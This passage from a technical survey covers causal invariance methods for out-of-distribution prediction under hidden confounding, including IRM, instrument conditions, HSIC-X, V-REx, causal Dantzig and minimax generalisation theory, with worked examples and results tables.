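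In the running example with A fixed at a and no intercept, the residual is (1 − b)a + (2 − b)H. IRM's condition becomes

b·[(1 − b)a² + (2 − b)] = 0,

which holds at b = 0 and at the slope that predicts best in that domain,

b = (a² + 2)/(a² + 1).

The instrument condition is (1 − b)a = 0. In any domain with a ≠ 0, it holds only at the causal coefficient, b = 1. At b = 1, the left side of IRM's condition equals 1 for every value of a, so the causal coefficient fails IRM's condition whatever the training domains.

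If the two domains have a = −1 and a = 1, the best slope is 1.5 in both, so IRM accepts it, even though it is the confounded least-squares predictor. If the domains instead have a = 0 and a = 3, the best slopes are 2 and 1.1, and only b = 0 satisfies IRM's condition in both. The table shows the slope each method selects and its risk in a new domain with a = 5.

| Training domains | Least squares: slope (risk) | IRM: slope (risk) | Instrument: slope (risk) |
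|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1 and 1 | 1.5 (6.5) | 1.5 (6.5) | 1 (1) |
| a = 0 and 3 | 1.18 (1.5) | 0 (29) | 1 (1) |

More varied domains improve least squares here but leave IRM with a predictor that does not depend on X. IRMv1 might not reach that predictor. Its penalty in the second case is 4b²[(2 − b)² + (11 − 10b)²], which has a global minimum at b = 0 and a local one near b = 1.10. Gradient descent in small steps from the least-squares slope would stop near 1.10, even though the objective is lowest close to b = 0 when λ is above about 4.

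The original two-level form also rejects 1.5. With an unrestricted w, any non-zero b preserves all the information in X, and the mean of Y given X = x is 2x − a, which depends on the domain. If b = 0, the mean of Y is a, which also depends on the domain, so no linear representation satisfies the constraint. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) similarly concludes, more generally, that when a confounder affects the outcome, typically no representation satisfies IRM's constraint. The reason is the shift in P(Y | X) seen earlier with the hospitals, which *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) also attributes to unobserved causes of the outcome.

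The instrument condition needs the domains to shift the average of X. In the example with X₁ and X₂, all variables have mean 0 in both domains, so every linear predictor satisfies the condition, including one that relies on X₂. In the coloured digits example, labels and colours are split about evenly in every domain, so a predictor based on colour has a residual with mean close to 0 even where the colours are reversed. IRM doesn't need a shift in the average because it can use changes in the strength of a correlation. It is the better choice when the inputs include effects of the outcome and the causes are unconfounded.

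### Failures without a confounder

Other criticisms apply even when no hidden variable affects the causes. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and d_e others have a relation that varies across domains. They show that, in the linear case, IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if the number of training domains exceeds d_e.

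A simple construction shows how IRM fails with fewer domains. Let the unstable features have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in domain e, where y is the label, 1 or −1. If there are no more domains than unstable dimensions, d_e, and the means are linearly independent, we can find a direction p such that the mean along p, divided by σ_e², is the same number c in every domain. The best weight on the combination of features along p is then 2c in every domain. This combination satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the training error, but its relation to the label may be quite different in the next domain. As with instruments, k domains can deal with at most k − 1 dimensions, but for IRM this limit applies only to the unstable features rather than to all the inputs.

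For nonlinear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a function that uses the stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier elsewhere. The two regions can be chosen so that the penalty is exponentially small in d_e, which makes the function very hard to tell from an invariant one. In a domain far from the training data, the function relies on the unstable features, and if their correlation with the label reverses strongly enough, it misclassifies almost every case.

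Kamath and colleagues show that the simplification behind IRMv1 can do harm by itself. They reduce the coloured digits to two bits. The digit bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour bit agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. Half the mean squared error in the test domain is 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified form, which fixes w at 1. The simplified form relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Adding training domains does not help as long as the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. The effect was milder with neural networks on actual images, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

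They raise two further problems. IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest training error, but another invariant predictor may have a lower worst-case risk. Exact invariance also rarely holds in finite samples. When they changed the probabilities in three training domains by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, the fixed-w form returned the zero predictor.

### Replies and later work

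Defenders of IRM replied partly by narrowing its scope. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) finds that IRM has no advantage over ordinary training under covariate shift, where P(Y | X) is stable, but does have one when the data involve confounders or effects of the label. It includes a confounded variant of the coloured digits on which IRM outperforms ordinary training. This result doesn't contradict the calculation above, because much depends on whether the confounder affects the causal features. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept that invariance is not enough for linear classification when the stable features already carry all the information about the label. They prove that adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries,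 addresses key failures of this kind.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) changes the invariance condition to hold the mean prediction for each label constant across domains, rather than the mean label for each prediction. On one version of the coloured digits, this approach had a test risk of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 under the same optimisation method and 0.24 for a predictor designed to ignore colour.

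More recent work has concentrated on the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to the few domains it has. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond those domains to imitate a more varied set. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) explain why a stronger penalty may still leave part of a shortcut in place. Near zero, the IRMv1 penalty grows with the square of the coefficient b, as in the formula above, so in a network where b is the product of two weights, the penalty is fourth-order in the weights. Wang and colleagues show that a fourth-order penalty of any finite strength shrinks a shortcut without removing it, whereas a second-order penalty can eliminate it. Neither extrapolating the penalty nor making it second-order would help in the running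 example, because the causal coefficient there fails the condition that the penalty enforces.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a frozen language model. They used three datasets and three sources of misleading cues: the label itself, a hidden confounder and biased selection. When they reversed the cues in the test domain, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

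On the three datasets with a confounder, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 63.8% for book reviews, from 24.4% to 69.9% for news articles and from 62.2% to 69.1% for film plots. A hidden coin toss influences the label in the same way in every domain and also determines a cue that the researchers insert into the text. Only the cue's reliability varies between domains. It contradicts the coin toss 1% of the time in one training domain, 10% of the time in the other and always in the test domain. The coin toss has no effect on the rest of the text, so the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues allows this kind of confounder.

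Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, then reversed the association for testing. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, but it reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals. They also inserted actors' names into film reviews as misleading cues. A penalty weight of 10 raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but reduced its accuracy to 70.4%. Kamath and colleagues had found no principled way to choose this weight without data from the test domain.

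## Invariance conditions that tolerate hidden confounders

IRM rejects the causal coefficient in the running example because the confounder makes the causal residual correlated with X. Other conditions accept this correlation and require only that some feature of the residual be the same in every domain. Write r = Y − f(X) for the residual and E_e for an average within domain e. Researchers have used four conditions of this kind:

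- Zero mean: E_e[r] = 0 in every domain. This is the instrument condition, with domains as the values of the instrument.
- Independence: r has the same distribution in every domain.
- Equal risks: E_e[r²] is the same in every domain.
- Equal covariance: for each input X_k, E_e[X_k·r] is the same in every domain. This average product is the covariance whenever r has mean 0.

To see which changes between domains each condition relies on, let A have mean a and mean square s in some domain of the running example, and let H have mean 0 and variance h. Then

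E_e[r] = (1 − b)a

E_e[r²] = (1 − b)²s + (2 − b)²h

E_e[Xr] = (1 − b)s + (2 − b)h.

At b = 1, these three quantities equal 0, h and h, so the causal coefficient passes every test as long as h is constant. The table shows which coefficients pass for four pairs of domains. H has variance 1 except in the last column, and A has mean 0 in the last two columns.

| Condition | A fixed at 0 and 3 | A fixed at −1 and 1 | Variance of A: 1 and 4 | Variance of A: 1 and 4; of H: 1 and 2 |
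|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean | 1 | 1 | any b | any b |
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Equal risks | 1 | any b | 1 | none |
| Equal covariance | 1 | any b | 1 | 1.25 |

Fixing A at −1 and 1 changes the mean of X but leaves s at 1. Every b then has the same risk and the same covariance in both domains, and a method that breaks the tie by training error returns the least-squares coefficient, b = 1.5. If only the variance of A changes, the mean residual is 0 for every b, so the zero-mean condition alone gives no information. If the variance of H also changes, the causal coefficient has a risk of 1 in one domain and 2 in the other, so it fails the other three conditions, but the zero-mean condition does not depend on h.

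The first column also depends on how the analyst handles constants. If the predictor is bX + c, least squares on the two domains gives b = 1.31 and c = −0.46, with a risk of 0.69 in both, so the confounded predictor already meets the equal-risk condition. Equal covariance has a similar problem if the analyst centres the data by subtracting the average of the domain means, because A then takes the values −1.5 and 1.5. A third domain at A = 6 would restore b = 1 under both conditions. The zero-mean condition gives b = 1 and c = 0 from the original two domains.

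### Independence and HSIC-X

Independence can identify a curved function from two domains, as the earlier example with parabolas showed. Saengkyongam and colleagues turn it into a training method called HSIC-X, after the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The criterion compares pairs of cases. It is positive if pairs with similar residuals also tend to have similar values of the instrument, and with a suitable measure of similarity it is zero only if the residual and the instrument are independent. Let K be the matrix of similarities between residuals, L the matrix of similarities between instrument values, and C the matrix that subtracts means. The estimate is then proportional to the trace of KCLC. Training has four steps:

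1. Start from the least-squares predictor.
2. Change its parameters by gradient descent to reduce the criterion, updating the scale of similarity as the residuals change.
3. Test whether the final residuals are independent of the instrument. If the test rejects, start again from random parameters.
4. Adjust the constant so that the residual averages to zero, because the criterion does not depend on it.

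A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds λ times the prediction error to the criterion and uses the largest λ at which the test still accepts independence.

Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the instrument changed the variance of X and, by an adjustable amount, its mean. When the mean did not change, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares, and HSIC-X did much better than both. With a two-valued instrument and a curved causal function, two-stage least squares failed no matter how much the mean changed. HSIC-X with a small neural network also had lower errors than DeepIV and DeepGMM, which use only the residual's mean. The HSIC-X criterion is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum, but starting from the true parameters helped only slightly, and only with a curved function and a two-valued instrument.

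They also re-estimated the effect of schooling on wages from a survey of 3,010 young men, with growing up near a four-year college as the instrument.

| Method | Increase in log wage per year of schooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

Only the HSIC-X interval excludes the least-squares estimate. The extra precision comes from the stronger assumption that, after adjustment for the recorded background variables, living near a college can affect wages, including their spread, only through schooling.

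Independence does not always single out one function. Suppose hospitals differ in how strongly their doctors respond to severity, so that

X = zH + N,  Y = X + H + M,

where N and M are independent noise and all three sources are standard normal. The mean of X never changes. Saengkyongam and colleagues use this model to show that independence can still identify b when z is itself normally distributed. But if there are only two domains, with z = 1 and z = 2, both b = 1 and b = 5/3 leave a residual with the same distribution in each. The wrong coefficient has the lower risk, 1.56 against 2, so choosing by training error would select it. A third domain with z = 0 rules it out. Equal covariance gives b = 4/3 from the first two domains, because the covariance of X with the causal residual is z, which differs between them.

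Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if a predictor's residual is independent of the instrument in training, its expected loss stays the same when the instrument's distribution changes, provided the new distribution includes only values that were possible in training. If the instrument is a hospital label, the result covers a new mixture of the training hospitals but not a new hospital.

A simulation tested the guarantee with two hidden confounders and an instrument that affected only one of the two inputs. As the shift grew, HSIC-X-pen and the causal function were both much more stable than least squares. HSIC-X-pen predicted better than the causal function under small shifts because it could use the input that the instrument did not affect as evidence about the second confounder.

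### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in risk between the training domains. Their method, V-REx, minimises

average of R_e(f) + λ · variance of R_e(f) across domains,

up to a rescaling of λ. They derive it from a worst-case problem in which the test risk is a weighted sum of the training risks. The weights add up to 1, but some may be negative. In the third column of the table, for instance, twice the risk at s = 4 minus the risk at s = 1 is

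7(1 − b)² + (2 − b)²,

which is exactly the risk in a new domain with s = 7. Weights of 2 and −1 thus imitate a domain more extreme than either of the originals. As the negative weights grow without limit, only a predictor with equal risks keeps the weighted sum bounded.

Requiring equal risks can also expose some shortcuts that the zero-mean condition misses. In the coloured digits, a classifier that relies on colour has different error rates in the two training domains, while one that relies on the digit has the same, higher error rate in both. Equalising the risks therefore means accepting more training errors. Krueger and colleagues found that increasing the penalty made the network ignore colour, and that good test performance could require a stronger penalty than the one that minimised the larger of the two training risks.

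The penalty does not distinguish a poor fit from noise that no predictor could remove. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it can force equally bad predictions in every domain, and that IRM has the advantage when some domains are noisier than others. Bellot and van der Schaar similarly note that with unobserved confounders there is no reason to expect the risks to be equal at the optimum.

Even when the causal coefficient gives equal risks, the estimate may approach it slowly as the penalty weight λ increases. With A fixed at 0 in one environment and 3 in the other, and no constant in the predictor, the two risks differ by 9(b − 1)². Their variance is therefore proportional to (b − 1)⁴, which is nearly flat around b = 1. Setting λ = 100 gives b = 1.056, and λ = 10,000 still gives b = 1.013. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty with fourth-order penalties in IRMv1.

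Having several inputs creates a further problem, because each pair of domains supplies only one equation. If the first input varies more in one domain and the second varies more in the other, errors in the two coefficients can offset each other, so a family of predictors has equal risks. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) say that V-REx lacks theoretical support for its motivation and function. They modify the penalty slightly and propose a rule for choosing its weight.

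### Equal covariance

Equal covariance supplies one equation per input for each pair of domains. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, introduced the condition for linear models and called it inner-product invariance. Let G_e be the matrix E_e[XXᵀ] and c_e the vector E_e[XY]. For two domains the estimator is

b = (G₁ − G₂)⁻¹(c₁ − c₂),

which is the least-squares formula with differences between domains in place of the moments themselves.

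The estimator relies on shift interventions, which add a quantity to X and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The added quantity must be uncorrelated with the existing noise, including the hidden confounder, and nothing may be added to Y. The covariance between X and the causal residual is then the same in every domain, however large it is. Measurement error in X does no harm if its variance is constant across domains, although this may not hold across hospitals that use different monitors.

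Two domains can therefore determine many coefficients, whereas the zero-mean condition would allow only one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs, only the second of which causes Y. A confounder affects the second input, the third input and Y. They drew 1,000 observations from each of two domains, and the variance of the inputs' own noise was 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second. The estimated coefficients were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, and the true values are 0, 1 and 0.

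The method still identifies the causal coefficients only if the domains differ enough. If one domain has no intervention, every input must receive a shift of its own in at least one of the others. Rothenhäusler and colleagues think this requirement may be unrealistic with many inputs, and offer a penalised version that assumes most coefficients are zero. Even if the coefficients remain under-identified, every solution has a residual whose distribution stays the same under new shifts of any size to the inputs that were shifted in training.

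In another confounded simulation, the causal Dantzig's nominal 95% intervals contained the true coefficient in 93% to 96% of runs at every sample size. For invariant causal prediction, which assumes no hidden confounders, coverage fell from 92% with 50 observations to 30% with 1,000, even excluding runs in which it rejected every model. But when a strong instrument shifts the mean of X, two-stage least squares is more reliable in small samples. With 20 observations per domain, its mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the causal Dantzig. With 100, both errors were 0.01.

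Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the domain means from the data before estimation. If two domains differ only in the mean of X, this subtraction makes G₁ and G₂ equal and leaves the estimator undefined, so the zero-mean condition is the better choice.

#### Equal gradients in neural networks

Bellot and van der Schaar reach the same condition from the gradient of the risk. With squared error, the derivative of the risk with respect to the coefficient of X_k is −2E_e[X_k·r]. IRM requires such derivatives to be zero in every domain, but under hidden confounding the causal function has non-zero derivatives that are equal across domains. Their method, DIRM, applies this to the final layer of a network and minimises

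average of R_e + λ · variance of the gradient of R_e across domains.

With A fixed at 0 and 3, this penalty is proportional to (b − 1)² rather than (b − 1)⁴, and λ = 100 is enough to give b = 1.0001. If the predictor includes a constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is −2E_e[r], so equal gradients also require equal mean residuals across environments. DIRM would then recover b = 1 even with A fixed at −1 and 1.

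Bellot and van der Schaar present the method as an extension to nonlinear models, but their identification result assumes that every mechanism g satisfies g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v), which means that any continuous mechanism must be linear. For neural networks, they instead support the method with a bound on the worst-case risk and with experiments.

In the confounded experiment, the true coefficients were 0 and 1. IRM and ordinary training gave biased estimates, while V-REx gave 0.14 and 0.62 and the equal-gradients condition gave 0.01 and 0.95. The printed model cannot have produced these numbers, because its equations always make Y zero when the confounder is present.

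Their medical experiments are more informative. The table gives accuracy on test data, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | DIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | 52.7 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| Parkinson's disease from speech | 62.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| Three-year survival with heart failure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 77.6 |

In the X-ray task, one hospital collection supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training domains but 10% of those in the test data, so image style was a misleading cue. The researchers deliberately hid a confounder only in the heart-failure task, where they removed age from the records. They trained on four clinical studies and tested on the fifth, holding out each study in turn. DIRM's advantage on this task was about 2 points.

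#### Worst-case risk without a causal model

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, start from the difference between the risks in two domains. The coefficients satisfy equal covariance exactly where this difference has zero slope. This explains the 1.25 in the table's last column, where the two risks are never equal but are closest at that value.

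The zero-slope point may be a saddle if each domain varies more than the other in some direction. Berarducci and colleagues therefore replace the negative eigenvalues of G₁ − G₂ with their absolute values, which makes the difference a convex function with its minimum at the same coefficients. They add γ/2 times this function to the average training risk. For linear predictors, the sum equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a bound that grows with γ. If the variance of A is 1 in one domain and 4 in the other, the sum equals the risk at s = 2.5 + 1.5γ, so the analyst can choose γ according to how large a shift to guard against.

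This result requires only finite second moments and holds even if the domains change Y directly. Under these assumptions, the favoured predictor need not be causal. In one simulation with a shift in Y, the coefficients approached 0.44 and −0.92 as γ grew, although the causal values were 1 and 0. A separate theorem gives conditions under which the limit is causal. One condition, that the mean of Y given its observed causes equals the causal function, fails in the running example because X carries information about H. The limit is still causal there because equal covariance and an invertible G₁ − G₂ are sufficient.

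Berarducci and colleagues tested causal regularisation on human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. One training domain held 11,485 untreated cells and the other held 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test domains were 417 other interventions. With all the training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of test domains. With only 100 cells from each training domain, causal regularisation had the lower error in 77%, mostly by small margins. This gain more likely came from reducing sampling noise than from reducing confounding bias. Confounding bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so if it were the main source of error, causal regularisation should have kept its advantage with the full data.

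Another experiment used a physical test rig with a known causal structure, a tunnel containing lamps, polarisers and light sensors. The task was to identify the five direct causes of one sensor's reading among 17 variables. The method selected some regularisation for 857 of 1,378 pairs of domains. In those pairs, the share of non-causes correctly excluded rose from 64.1% to 68.1%, while the share of causes found fell from 64.7% to 63.7%.

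### Treatments and outcomes with two values

Of the four conditions, only the zero-mean condition suits a yes-or-no treatment and outcome. In the earlier hospital example, comparing the average death rates of North and West gave the drug's true effect, a fall of 10 percentage points. The equal-covariance condition, with the recommended centring, instead gives a rise of 21 points.

This happens because a yes-or-no treatment cannot receive an additive shift. West treats more of both the severely and the mildly ill, which lowers the covariance between treatment and severity from 0.15 to 0.10. The equal-risk condition also fails at the true effect, where the mean squared residual is 0.179 in North and 0.166 in West. These values differ because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. The distribution of the residual differs for the same reason, so the independence condition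 fails at the true effect too.

### Predictors that pass in training and fail in a new domain

All these conditions apply to the training domains, but the analyst needs a property that lasts. Gnecco and colleagues call a function invariant if its residual has the same distribution in every possible domain, including those at test. They compare this with three properties that an analyst can check in training, where Z is the instrument:

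invariant ⊆ r independent of Z ⊆ E[r | Z] = 0 ⊆ E[rZ] = 0.

If the constant is chosen so that the residual averages to zero, each set contains the one before it. If Z is a set of domain labels, the last two properties are equivalent. Gnecco and colleagues place V-REx in the E[r | Z] = 0 set with the added requirement of equal risks, but the V-REx penalty does not force the mean residual to be zero in each domain. For example, when A is fixed at −1 in one domain and 1 in the other, least squares has a risk of 0.5 in both, but its mean residuals are 0.5 and −0.5.

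When several functions pass, a common rule is to take the one with the lowest training risk. Gnecco and colleagues give two examples in which a function that exploits the confounder passes a training condition. Let

X = A + H,  Y = H + U,

where H and U are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is 0, with a risk of 2/3 in every domain.

In the first example, A is −1 or 1 in training. X is then negative in one domain and positive in the other, so its sign reveals A. The function

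g(x) = x + 1 for x between −2 and 0, and x − 1 for x between 0 and 2,

with constant values of −1 and 1 beyond that range, recovers H exactly. Its residual is U in both domains, which is independent of A, and its risk is 1/3, half that of the causal function. In a new domain with A = 3, X lies between 2 and 4 and g always predicts 1. The residual is H + U − 1, and the risk rises to 5/3.

The failure can occur even when X stays well inside its training range. If A = 0 in the new domain, X lies between −1 and 1, but its sign no longer indicates A. The function g is then off by 1 in one direction or the other, and its risk is 4/3, twice that of the causal function. Independence in training guarantees invariance only if every combination of A, X and Y in the new domains was also possible in training.

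The second example adds A = 0 to the training data, with probability 1/6, and splits the rest equally between −1 and 1. Now g fails the independence condition, because its residual is more spread out at A = 0 than elsewhere. But the errors of 1 and −1 cancel on average, so g still satisfies the zero-mean condition in all three domains. Its training risk is 1/2, below the causal function's 2/3, so a method that selects the most accurate predictor with zero-mean residuals would rank g above the causal function. Gnecco and colleagues designed the boosted control function to be invariant in new domains as well.

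## When the causal function is the best worst-case predictor

An analyst who has avoided these traps and knows the causal function f must still decide whether to predict with it in a new domain. That depends on what can differ there. In the running example, it depended on how far A could move. Christiansen and colleagues develop a general theory that also covers curved functions.

The analyst sees only the training distribution, and several models may produce the same training distribution but different test distributions. Let 𝓜 be the class of models under consideration and 𝓘 the set of interventions that may occur at test time. Christiansen and colleagues say that a training distribution admits distribution generalisation to 𝓘 if, for every tolerance τ > 0, there is a single function g such that

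sup over i in 𝓘 of E_M(i)[(Y − g(X))²] ≤ inf over h of sup over i in 𝓘 of E_M(i)[(Y − h(X))²] + τ

for every model M in 𝓜 that produces the training distribution. M(i) is the model M after intervention i. The left side is the worst-case risk of g. The first term on the right is the lowest worst-case risk that somebody who knew M could achieve, and a predictor that achieves it is called minimax. So one predictor has to be nearly the best possible under every model that fits the training data.

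Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well an analyst can do when conditions related to this definition fail. For linear models with hidden confounding, they look for the predictor that minimises the largest risk over all the interventions and over all the models that fit the training data.

### Interventions that remove or preserve confounding

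With Y = f(X) + ε as before, the risk of any predictor g under an intervention i on X or A splits into three terms:

E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ε) + 2E_i[ε(f(X) − g(X))].

The first term is the risk added by departing from the causal function. The second is the variance of the error, which these interventions do not change. The third is the change in risk from using X as evidence about the confounder. For g = f, the first and third terms are zero, so the causal function has risk Var(ε) in every domain. Another predictor has lower risk only in domains where the third term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

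For the predictor bX in the running example, the three terms are (b − 1)²(s + 1), 1 and −2(b − 1). With the least-squares coefficient of 1.5, they are 0.5, 1 and −1 in training, and 2.5, 1 and −1 at s = 9. The error from departing from f grows with the shift, while the reduction in error from the confounder stays the same.

Christiansen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention by their effect on the third term. A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H, so the third term is zero. Assigning doses by lottery would do this, as does prescribing without regard to severity, which is what doctors at South hospital do.

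Under a confounding-preserving intervention, H can influence X only through the same term as in training. The new X may be any function of that term, of A and its contribution to X, and of fresh noise. One such intervention adds 5 units to every patient's dose, which gives X = A + H + 5 in the running example. Sicker patients still get higher doses, so the dose is still evidence of severity. Giving every patient the same dose meets both definitions.

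### When one domain removes the confounding

If the possible test domains include even one with a confounding-removing intervention, the causal function is minimax. The proof has two steps:

1. The causal function has risk Var(ε) in every domain, so its worst-case risk is also Var(ε).
2. In the domain without confounding, any predictor g has risk E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ε), which is at least Var(ε). No predictor can therefore have a lower worst-case risk than f.

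This result holds whatever the other domains look like, but the causal function's worst-case risk may be only slightly lower than that of another function. Suppose s can take any value from 1 to 9, and that in one further domain a lottery assigns X with variance 2. The causal coefficient has a risk of 1 in every domain, while b = 1.1 has a risk of 1.02 in the lottery domain and between 0.82 and 0.9 in the others. An analyst who thinks the lottery domain is unlikely could reasonably prefer b = 1.1.

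The proof also assumes that the error has the same variance in every domain, which may not hold for a yes-or-no outcome such as death. For example, if North and South are the only possible test hospitals, the causal function, with the right constant for their mix of patients, predicts a 17.5% risk of death for treated patients and 27.5% for untreated ones. Its mean squared error is 0.172 in South and 0.179 in North. Predicting 22.5% for everybody gives 0.174 in both. A predictor that ignores the drug therefore has a lower worst-case mean squared error than the causal function, even though South's prescribing removes the confounding.

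Third, the intervention must make every input independent of the confounder. To see why, we can add a second input W = H + N to the running example, where N is independent noise with variance 1. W might be the number of blood pressure readings in the earlier example. The causal function is still X, with a risk of 1. But the predictor X + W/2 has residual (H − N)/2 and therefore a risk of 0.5. If no test domain changes how nurses take readings, this predictor has half the risk of the causal function in every domain, including one where a lottery assigns X.

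Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study which inputs a predictor should keep when people react to it. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Adding a safety feature lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, but picking a different colour may lower only the premium. Kühne and colleagues recommend using a set of inputs called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of Y and those direct effects of Y that nobody can manipulate, whether directly or through another effect of Y. It also contains the other direct causes of those effects.

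A predictor based on the stable blanket provably has a risk no higher than one based on the direct causes alone, whatever the intervention. It is also minimax among all predictors if, for every possible domain, interventions can produce another domain where the stable blanket has the same distribution but the inputs outside it add no information about Y.

Without such strong interventions, the predictor based on the stable blanket may not have the lowest worst-case error. For example, let Y be a fair coin toss and let X₂ be an effect of Y that people can manipulate. X₁ equals Y when X₂ = 0 and differs from Y with probability 10% when X₂ = 1. The stable blanket is empty because X₁ is downstream of X₂, so the predictor based on it always predicts 1/2 and has a mean squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.9 when X₁ = 1 and 0.1 when X₁ = 0 gives an error of at most 0.09, however people manipulate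 X₂.

### When every domain keeps some confounding

The causal function can still be minimax if no domain removes the confounding, provided the shifts are unlimited. For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues show that it is the only minimax solution when

sup over i in 𝓘 of λ_min(E_i[XXᵀ]) = ∞,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. In other words, some intervention must make every linear combination of the inputs as variable as one likes. If hospitals can shift doses without limit but never shift blood pressure, the condition fails, and a predictor may gain by using blood pressure as evidence about the confounder.

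With bounded shifts, the minimax predictor generally differs from f, and anchor regression is one way to estimate it. But it cannot differ arbitrarily. Any g whose worst-case risk is no higher than that of the causal function satisfies

sup over i in 𝓘 of E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ 4Var(ε).

To see why, let D be the root mean square difference between f and g in some domain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third term of the risk is at least −2D√Var(ε). If the risk of g is at most Var(ε), then D² − 2D√Var(ε) ≤ 0, so D is at most twice the standard deviation of the error.

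The running example attains this bound. If A is always 0, then b = 3 has a risk of 1, the same as the causal coefficient, and the mean square difference between 3X and X is 4. Larger shifts narrow the range of coefficients that do at least as well as b = 1. If s can be anything up to S, that range runs from 1 to 1 + 2/(S + 1), and the mean square difference is at most 4/(S + 1).

The best coefficient in that range is 1 + 1/(S + 1). Kostin and colleagues give the formula for several inputs. It also adds a confounding term to the causal coefficients, and this term shrinks as the shifts grow. The analyst has to supply S to use the formula, and the table shows what happens if that guess is wrong.

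| Largest s expected | Best b | Worst-case risk if the guess is right | Risk if s turns out to be 25 | Largest s at which it does no worse than b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 7 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 19 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 51 |

The last column is 2S + 1, so the analyst can underestimate the mean square of the shift by a factor of two and still do no worse than the causal coefficient. Overestimating it is safer. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the true set of interventions lies inside the assumed one, the minimax predictor for the assumed set has a worst-case risk no higher than that of f. Otherwise the predictor's risk can be higher, and arbitrarily so with linear predictors and unlimited shifts. Misjudging the kind of intervention also matters. If a lottery assigns X in the new domain and X is not always 0, every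 b other than 1 does worse than the causal coefficient.

### When interventions change the confounder's effect on the inputs

The analyst may know both the causal function and the set of interventions and still be unable to find a minimax predictor. Christiansen and colleagues show this with a model of four lines:

A := ε_A

H := σε_H

X := γA + ε_X + H/σ

Y := βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and, for simplicity, variance 1. σ sets the scale of H but does not affect the training data, because H enters X and Y only as H/σ, which equals ε_H. If γ is not 0, A is a valid instrument and identifies β exactly.

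Now let the intervention be X := iH for some positive number i. For example, a new hospital might measure severity directly and set each dose at i times the result. Then X = iσε_H, and the risk of bX is

(1 − (b − β)iσ)² + 1.

For a single known i, the best coefficient is b = β + 1/(iσ), which has a risk of 1. But the analyst cannot learn σ from the training data. The risk of any fixed b other than β becomes arbitrarily large as σ grows, while β has a risk of 2 for every σ, twice the lowest possible. No coefficient is close to the best for every σ, so distribution generalisation fails.

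The causal coefficient β would be the best choice here under Kostin and colleagues' criterion, which also takes the worst case over models that fit the training data. It is the only coefficient whose risk stays bounded over all values of σ.

Confounding-preserving interventions avoid this problem because the analyst can learn from the training data how the relevant error terms vary together. In the running example, Y − f(X) and the control-function residual X − A both equal H. The analyst can therefore derive the joint distribution of X and Y under any stated change in A, and use it to calculate the minimax coefficient. This calculation starts from f, so an instrument is useful even when the causal function isn't the best predictor.

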